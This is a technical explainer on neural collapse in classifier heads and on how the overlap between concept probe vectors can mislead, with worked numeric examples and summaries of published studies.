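Ranking pairs of classes by overlap only works if the overlaps differ. As image classifiers train for a long time, the overlaps differ less and less because the angles between class vectors become more equal. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) introduced the term "neural collapse" for the process behind this change. If a fully collapsed network still confused some pairs more than others, we could not use overlap to predict which ones.

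### Four changes late in training

Training usually continues after a network labels every training image correctly, because it can still raise the probabilities of the right classes. Papyan and colleagues observed four changes during this phase:

- The hidden states of each class k shrink towards their mean, μₖ.
- The class means become equally spaced. If g is the average of all the class means, the centred means mₖ = μₖ − g approach equal lengths, and the cosine between any two approaches −1/(K − 1) for K classes. They then point to the corners of a regular simplex.
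- The class vectors align with the centred means, so that each wₖ approaches the same multiple of mₖ.
- The head's decisions approach a simpler rule, which is to pick the class whose mean lies nearest to the hidden state.

The nearest-mean rule follows from the equal lengths and the alignment. The squared distance from a hidden state to a class mean is

‖h − μₖ‖² = ‖h − g‖² − 2 mₖ · (h − g) + ‖mₖ‖²

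The first term is the same for every class, and the last term is too when the centred means have equal lengths. The nearest mean therefore belongs to the class with the largest mₖ · (h − g). If wₖ is a multiple of mₖ and the biases account for g, that class also has the highest logit.

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, each with the same number of images per class. They tried 10 learning rates for each network on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other datasets, 480 training runs in all. For each combination of network and dataset, they kept the run with the lowest final test error. Training lasted 300 or 350 epochs.

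They tracked the standard deviation of the overlaps, their average distance from −1/(K − 1), the gap between class vectors and centred means, and the scatter within classes relative to the scatter between them. All four fell towards zero as training went on. The head and the nearest-mean rule also disagreed on fewer and fewer test images.

At the end of training, the networks still mislabelled 9 to 11 percent of test images on CIFAR-10, 23 to 36 percent on CIFAR-100 and 36 to 50 percent on ImageNet. Training them beyond the point where they made almost no training errors raised test accuracy by a median of only 0.35 percentage points. If uneven overlaps had caused many of the mistakes, evening them out should have helped more, although the overlaps had already become somewhat more even by that point.

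### Does equal overlap mean equal confusion?

At the limit of neural collapse, every pair of classes has the same overlap, −0.11 for 10 classes and −0.001 for 1,000. Papyan and colleagues infer from this symmetry that there is "no tendency towards higher confusion between any two classes than any other ...". If so, an ImageNet classifier would confuse two breeds of terrier no more often than a terrier and a teapot.

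That conclusion also requires the noise to be equal in every direction. When class vectors are measured from g, a collapsed network meets all the other conditions under which overlap determines the pairwise error rate, but not this one. Papyan and colleagues assume equal noise when they prove that a simplex gives the lowest error rate as the noise approaches zero.

Without that assumption, the margin-to-noise ratio of class i against class j at the limit is

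r = (R/σᵢⱼ) √(K / (2(K − 1)))

where R is the length of the centred means and σᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of class i's hidden states along the line between the two means. Only σᵢⱼ can differ between pairs. (The formula also assumes that new images of a class have the same mean as its training images. If new cat images lie closer to dogs on average, that adds to the confusion.)

Suppose a head without biases has reached the limit with four classes, whose class vectors are also their means:

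| Class | Animal (+) or vehicle (−) | Cat (+) or dog (−) | Car (+) or truck (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| car | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| truck | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Every pair has an overlap of −0.33. The training images lie at the means, so the classifier labels them all correctly. Suppose that new cat images vary with a standard deviation of 1 in the second entry and 0.3 in the other two, because some cats look like dogs but few look like vehicles. The classifier labels 7.9 percent of the new cat images as dogs and about 0.015 percent as cars. If the images varied equally in every direction, the two mistakes would be equally common.

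Equal angles between class means don't guarantee that the classes form tight clusters. *The Sign Code* (2026) describes wide networks whose class means were almost equiangular, although the scatter within classes was larger than the scatter between classes.

### New images do not collapse

The example depends on the hidden states of new images still scattering around their class mean after those of the training images have stopped, and experiments support this. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained three kinds of network on each of five image collections until the training loss was almost zero. They then divided the average squared distance between hidden states and their class mean by the average squared distance between class means and the overall mean. For test images, this ratio did not become negligible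 in any setting and stayed far above the ratio for training images.

They also looked for a weaker kind of collapse, in which each test image lands on one of K points but possibly the wrong one. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show this either. The stronger kind can be ruled out in theory, because if test images always collapsed to the right point, whatever the size of the training set, a network trained on ten images would classify new images as well as any classifier could.

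Collapse on training images is therefore poor evidence of how a network will handle new ones. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites the extreme case of networks that collapsed even though their training labels were random. A network trained on random labels learns nothing about the classes, so its collapse doesn't help it classify new images.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, show that collapsed hidden states still contain information about what the images look like, which bears on whether new images scatter towards similar classes. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs of dissimilar classes, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The hidden states collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the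 original classes. A clustering program found these without using the original labels, and a linear probe trained on its cluster assignments identified the ten classes in test images with 93 percent accuracy. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs.

When Yang and colleagues trained networks on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, how well the narrower classes within a category separated depended on their similarity. Bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together but apart from buses and trains in the same category, and crabs stayed mixed with lobsters. This separation within categories appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG.

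Another of their experiments is nearly enough on its own to show that overlap doesn't predict confusion. They split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two halves with different labels, giving 20 labels. Nothing in a new cat image shows which half it belongs to, so a classifier that recognises it as a cat can only guess between the halves. At the limit, the two halves of cat would have an overlap of −0.05, the same as half of cat and half of truck. The network would still confuse the two halves of cat about half the time, but would rarely confuse cats with trucks.

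### Uneven errors in ordinary networks

The most direct test would be a confusion matrix for a network trained on natural classes and close to the neural collapse limit. Papyan and colleagues report only overall test accuracies, so we can't tell from them whether the networks tend to confuse similar classes.

In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others, and counted how often a network's answer fell into the right group, whether or not the exact class was correct. A ResNet-50 gave the exact class for 79 percent of test images and the right group for 97.7 percent. With random groups of the same sizes, it gave the right group for 87.6 percent. So 89 percent of its mistakes stayed within the true group, compared with 41 percent for random groups. The shares were nearly the same for a ResNet-18, a MobileNet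 and a vision transformer.

Nobody has shown that these four networks were near collapse. Malashin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 with Papyan's settings, but they measured its collapse on training images and didn't break down its test errors. The claim that collapsed networks confuse classes unevenly therefore depends on the theoretical argument and the scatter of test images. Equal overlaps are compatible with very unequal confusion, but nobody has measured how unequal it is in practice.

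### What incomplete collapse leaves behind

Real networks only approach equal angles, and even small differences between angles are enough to rank pairs of classes. Hui and colleagues found noticeable scatter even among training images in some networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. In *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022), the average cosine between the centred means of different classes approached the predicted value in ordinary networks, but individual pairs varied much more than in networks trained with a method designed to induce collapse.

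As with a large vocabulary, statistics for the whole head can hide the few pairs with high overlap. If 500 of the 499,500 pairs in a 1,000-class head kept an overlap of 0.5 and the rest reached the limit, the standard deviation of the overlaps would be only 0.016.

Some evidence suggests that the remaining differences are informative. In Yang and colleagues' network with 20 labels, the hidden states of two halves of the same class were still closer together at the end of training than those of different classes. If the class vectors were arranged the same way, the pairs with the most overlap would have been exactly those that no classifier can tell apart. The angles in Shalev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks also remained informative, although the networks' test accuracies were above 90 percent.

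However, the information seems to fade later in training. Malashin and colleagues compared the distances between classes in a ResNet-50 with their distances in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly in the first five epochs, peaked at 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. Filus and Żarski saw a similar rise and fall in the agreement between overlaps and errors.

*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses the spread of the overlaps to help find unlabelled test inputs that a network misclassifies. The method calculates the standard deviation of the overlaps for each of the last 90 percent of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. It starts with the final checkpoint and keeps adding the one whose standard deviation differs most from those already selected, until it has 30.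 It then ranks an input high if its predicted probabilities change a lot between these checkpoints and the final one, and if the final network gives its two most probable classes similar probabilities.

They scored each ranking by how early the mistakes appeared, with 1 as the best possible score. Averaged over 14 combinations of dataset and network, ranking by changes in prediction scored 0.885 without the selection step and 0.903 with it. The full method scored 0.909.

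More than half of the gain from the selection step came from one network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, where the score rose from 0.715 to 0.851. But a head with two classes has only one pair of class vectors, so the standard deviation of its overlaps is always zero and can't distinguish one checkpoint from another. Something else must explain that improvement, perhaps which checkpoints the method happens to pick when all are tied. Without the two film-review networks, the average gain is 0.009 instead of 0.018. The standard deviation is also a single number for the whole head, so it doesn't show which classes the network confuses.

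### Language models

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists three conditions for full collapse: at most d + 1 classes, the same number of examples of each class, and noise-free labels, meaning that nearly identical hidden states always have the same label. Language models don't meet the first two because their tokens far outnumber their dimensions and some tokens are thousands of times as common as others. They also don't meet the third after short contexts such as "I like", which many different words can follow.

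Long contexts, by contrast, almost never occur twice in the training text, so nearly all of them have only one recorded next token. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (*Structure Before Collapse*, 2026) ask why language models trained on such data still represent similarities in meaning, even though full collapse would erase them. They trained small transformers on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input combined an identifying number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes, and the model had to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle".

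After 30 epochs, the hidden states of inputs that shared a colour or a shape were similar, even when their labels differed. By epoch 10,000, equal separation between labels had replaced most of this structure. In a harder language with a tree-like grammar and 16 labels, models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of the structure than wider models did. Real language models typically see most of their training text only once, so they might stay in the early stage, but Zhao and colleagues leave this question open.

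Zhao and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the final angles depend on how often each label occurs, even when a model trains to the limit. Two tokens could then overlap more than other pairs because of their frequencies, even if they are never both plausible at the same place in a sentence.

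## Comparing separately trained concept probes

Each training example changes all the class vectors of a softmax head together, but concept probes are trained independently. A researcher trains a separate yes/no linear probe for each concept, using examples with and without it. In work on image networks, the resulting vector is called a concept activation vector. The cosine between two such vectors depends partly on the noise in the hidden states, the choice of examples and the training method. A high cosine between the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" is therefore not enough to show that the model merges the two concepts, though researchers often conclude that it does. Two probes can have a cosine of 0.99 even though neither responds to the other's concept.

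### Filters and patterns

A probe vector has to respond to its concept and also cancel anything that would disturb the reading. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the problem this causes for brain recordings. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although that sensor picks up none of the brain signal.

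The best linear classifier can even give more weight to an entry that is uninformative on its own than to an informative one. In another of their examples, two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second entry alone carries no information about the class. But its noise is correlated with the noise in the first entry, so the best linear classifier gives the second entry twice the weight of the first. Here, a classifier that reads only the first entry mislabels 6.9 percent of cases, while the best linear classifier mislabels 1.0 percent.

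Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the vector that the signal adds to the data a pattern. A probe vector is a filter, and a representation vector is a pattern. If the columns of a matrix W are filters, the columns of A are the matching patterns:

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states and Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the probes' outputs. For a single probe, the pattern is the covariance of each entry of the hidden state with the probe's output, divided by the variance of that output. The filter and the pattern point in the same direction if the entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in practice. If the probe's output still contains noise, the pattern will too.

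Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a distractor was much stronger than the signal. The filters from logistic regression correlated at 0.44 with the true pattern, and at 0.65 to 0.76 when large weights were penalized. After conversion, the correlation was 0.96 to 0.99.

### Near-parallel probes for independent concepts

The same effect can make the probes of two unrelated concepts nearly parallel. Let s and t be two independent concepts, each equal to 1 when present and −1 when absent, with even odds. Let n be a nuisance, such as the brightness of the image, that varies independently of both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the hidden state is

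h = (s + n, t + n, 0.1n)

The probe (1, 0, −10) returns s + n − 10 × 0.1n = s, and the probe (0, 1, −10) returns t. Both readings are exact. The dot product of the two probe vectors is 100 and each has a squared length of 101, so their overlap is 100/101, or 0.99. Nearly all of the overlap comes from the third entry. That is the only entry where n appears alone, and it appears there as only 0.1n, so both probes need a large weight to cancel n.

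To find the pattern for s, we multiply the covariance matrix by the probe vector:

| Row of Σₓ | Times (1, 0, −10) |
|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0.1) | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| (1, 2, 0.1) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.01) | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |

The output has variance 1, so the pattern for s is (1, 0, 0). The pattern for t is (0, 1, 0), so the two are orthogonal.

However, the patterns make poor probes. Using (1, 0, 0) as a probe gives s + n, which has the wrong sign in 16 percent of examples. Using (0, 1, 0) gives t + n, so these two orthogonal vectors give readings with a correlation of 0.5, even though the concepts are independent. The near-parallel vectors in this example give uncorrelated readings.

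The near-parallel probes that Garg and colleagues constructed also share a large component, but that component has almost no effect on any reading. In this example, removing the shared component would bring the nuisance back. The size of the shared component depends on the units of the third entry. If a researcher rescales every entry to a variance of 1, a common step before training, the exact probes become (1.41, 0, −1) and (0, 1.41, −1), which give the same scores but have an overlap of only 0.33.

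### Regularisation and the difference of means

Probes usually have a penalty on large weights. In ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with such a penalty, the probe vector for s is

w = (Σₓ + λI)⁻¹ Cov(h, s)

where λ is the strength of the penalty, I is the identity matrix and Cov(h, s) lists the covariance of each entry of h with s. The penalty has the same effect as adding independent noise with variance λ to every entry. In the example with the shared nuisance, it changes the probes as follows:

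| Penalty λ | Overlap of the two probes | Response of the s probe to t, relative to its response to s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | −0.33 |
| 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 1 | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| 10 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| Limit as λ grows | 0 | 0 |

The hidden states and labels are the same in every row. A weight of −10 incurs a large penalty, so the s probe partly uses the second entry, t + n, to cancel n, which makes it respond to t as well. At λ = 0.01, the presence of t lowers the reading for s, even though the probes still have an overlap of 0.86.

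As the penalty λ grows, the probe's direction approaches Cov(h, s). Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Navigating Neural Space* that, for a yes/no concept, this is the direction from the mean hidden state of the examples without the concept to the mean of those with it. Logistic regression has the same limit. So taking the difference of means and training a lightly penalised probe can give very different overlaps on the same data.

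Pahde and colleagues also tested whether the difference of means or the weights of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, lie closer to the concept's true direction. To estimate the true direction, they made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. The difference of means was closer in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three image collections. The support vector machine was better at identifying which images contained the concept.

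The better choice of vector therefore depends on its use. In one experiment, Pahde and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 that relied on timestamps to recognise melanoma, penalising any sensitivity along the timestamp vector. On test images that all had a timestamp, accuracy rose from 54 percent to 59 percent with the support vector machine's vector and to 73 percent with the difference of means. On images without timestamps, accuracy fell from 84 percent to 82 percent with the support vector machine's vector and to 76 percent with the difference of means. For detecting whether a concept is present, they recommend the classifier's weights.

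### Labels that occur together

The difference of means has its own weakness: it picks up any other concept that tends to appear in the same examples. Suppose the presence of s adds the vector aₛ to the hidden state and the presence of t adds aₜ. The difference of means for s is then

aₛ + δaₜ, where δ = P(t present | s present) − P(t present | s absent)

Two equally common concepts, s and t, can have orthogonal representation vectors of length 1 and still have overlapping difference vectors if the concepts are correlated. If t is present in 70 percent of the examples with s and 30 percent of those without, the difference between these rates, δ, is 0.4. The overlap of the two difference vectors is then 2δ/(1 + δ²), or 0.69.

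Labels that exclude each other instead lower the overlap between their difference vectors. If every image has exactly one of three equally common colours, and the classifier stores the colours along orthogonal directions of equal length, the difference vector for red is the red direction minus half of the blue and half of the green. Any two of the three difference vectors then have an overlap of −0.5.

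In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found this kind of similarity in networks trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. The difference-of-means vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" were very similar, and these attributes often appear together in the photographs. The researchers adjusted all the vectors together, with a penalty on every overlap. Within 300 passes through the data, the vectors were nearly orthogonal and still detected their concepts almost as well on average. Detection improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young".

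These concepts could therefore be read without high overlap between their vectors. But the test photographs contained the usual combinations, so part of the "beard" vector's score could still have come from detecting neckties. Erogullari and colleagues provide more direct evidence by adding the original and adjusted "necktie" vectors to the hidden states of a face generator. The original vector also produced moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted one mostly added just the necktie. This comparison is based on a few example pictures.

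In a more controlled experiment, the researchers put a timestamp on 40 percent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 percent of the others. They then added a white box to 50 percent of the photographs with a timestamp and 10 percent of those without, so δ was 0.4. Removing the original timestamp vector from a network's hidden states substantially reduced its accuracy on unaltered photographs. When they removed the adjusted vector instead, the network did well on photographs with and without timestamps.

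Orthogonality is still a doubtful goal for probes in general. In the shared-nuisance example, only the vectors (1, 0, −10) and (0, 1, −10) read their concepts exactly, so any orthogonal pair would be less accurate. For patterns, the formula of Haufe and colleagues is an alternative that doesn't force a particular angle. Applying it to both probes together corrects for the correlation between the concepts through Σₛ⁻¹. If the probes are exact, this recovers aₛ and aₜ at whatever angle the model stores them.

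Co-occurrence can also mislead researchers about what a model uses. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. When colours and shapes were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive overlap. When only triangles could be red, there was a small overlap. When red and triangle always occurred together, the overlap was close to that between repeated vectors for the same concept. High overlap is inevitable if the probes' training examples follow the same rule, because the labels "red" and "triangle" apply to exactly the same images.

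Nicolson and colleagues then measured how often a small step along each vector raised the network's score for "striped triangle". In the version where only triangles could be red, a step along the "red" vector often raised that score, which suggested that the network used colour. Yet the network correctly recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test, whatever their colour. They conclude that the "red" vector had this effect because it overlapped with the other vectors.

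### Few examples and shared negatives

Probes trained on few examples vary from sample to sample. With 4,096 dimensions and 140 examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of the training examples, including a random one, so testing it on new examples is the only way to tell whether it has learned the concept.

Sampling error also lowers the measured overlap between similar directions. Suppose the means with and without a concept lie 10 noise standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions, and the noise is equal in every direction. Two difference vectors for this concept, each computed from its own 70 positive and 70 negative examples, overlap by only about 0.46. With 1,000 of each, the overlap rises to 0.92. At 70 of each, an overlap of 0.4 between two concepts could therefore mean that their true directions are nearly the same. If the errors are independent, dividing the measured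 overlap by the overlap between repeats for the same concept estimates the true overlap, here 0.4/0.46 = 0.87. When the two concepts have different repeat overlaps, the divisor is the square root of their product.

If two probes share their negative examples, their errors are not independent, because both difference vectors subtract the same mean, including its sampling error. For two meaningless concepts with p positive examples each and q shared negatives, the expected overlap is about p/(p + q), or 0.5 when p = q.

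Nicolson and colleagues found a related problem with medical concepts in photographs of skin lesions. They trained probes for regular and irregular blood-vessel structures, using images with neither structure as the negatives for both probes. The two probes had an overlap of 0.11 although the concepts are opposites, while "regular" had zero or negative overlap with every other concept. The pattern disappeared when they used random images as negatives. They attribute it to the shared negatives, which could produce it through sampling error or because both positive groups show blood vessels and the negatives don't.

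### Applying each probe to the other concept

To find out whether a probe for s responds to t, we can apply it to examples that contain t but not s. The test needs labelled examples that played no part in training the probes, divided into four groups: neither concept, only s, only t, and both. The groups should be alike in other respects, and should contain about as many other concepts as usual, since interference from several active concepts can add up. The cross-response is then

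(mean score for only t − mean score for neither) / (mean score for only s − mean score for neither)

A value of 0 means that adding t doesn't change the average reading for s, and a value of 1 means that t raises it as much as s does. Here are the mean scores for three of the probes described above, each scaled so that adding s raises the score by 2:

| Probe for s | Overlap with the t probe | Neither | Only s | Only t | Both | Cross-response |
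|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, with shared nuisance | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same example, penalty 0.01 | 0.86 | −0.67 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Difference of means, co-occurring labels | 0.69 | −1.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.40 |

The pair with the highest overlap has no cross-response, and the pair with the lowest overlap has the largest positive one. The probe for t needs the same test, because the response can differ in the other direction.

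Means can hide errors on individual examples. The vector (1, 0, 0) has a cross-response of 0 in the shared-nuisance example but gives the wrong sign in 16 percent of cases, so the table should also record the share of each group that scores above the probe's threshold. Nicolson and colleagues use a strict form of this test, counting the vector for s as entangled with t only if every example with t scores higher on that vector than every example without t.

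Two comparisons help to interpret the cosine between concept probes. Repeated probes for the same concept, trained on separate examples, show how high the cosine could be if the concepts had the same direction. Probes trained on shuffled labels show how much overlap to expect by chance. They are a better baseline than random directions because hidden states often vary mainly in a few directions. If all the variation were spread evenly over 50 dimensions, difference vectors from shuffled labels would typically overlap by 0.14.

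A large cross-response can come from the model or from the probe's training. Retraining both probes on equal numbers from the four groups removes the correlation between the labels. If the cross-response persists, the next step is to train a new probe to distinguish "only s" from "only t". If the new probe succeeds on new examples, the model has not merged the concepts, however similar the original vectors are. In the shared-nuisance example, the vector (1, −1, 0) separates the two groups perfectly, since it returns s − t and n cancels. If the new probe fails despite plenty of training examples, the layer probably doesn't separate the concepts linearly.

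The test requires examples of one concept without the other. A researcher working with artificial images can generate them, such as a red square when the network saw only red triangles in training, but the result then shows how the network handles an unfamiliar input.

Scores can also be used to compare probes from different language models. Cosines between these probes' vectors are meaningless because the models' hidden states have unrelated coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. Lee and Kondor prove that if two sets of linear probes give the same scores on the same inputs, the parts of the hidden states that the probes respond to are equivalent up to a change of coordinates. They used this idea to transfer safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labelled examples for Mistral. The method ignores every direction that no probe in the set responds to, so a monitor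 that depends on such a direction won't transfer.
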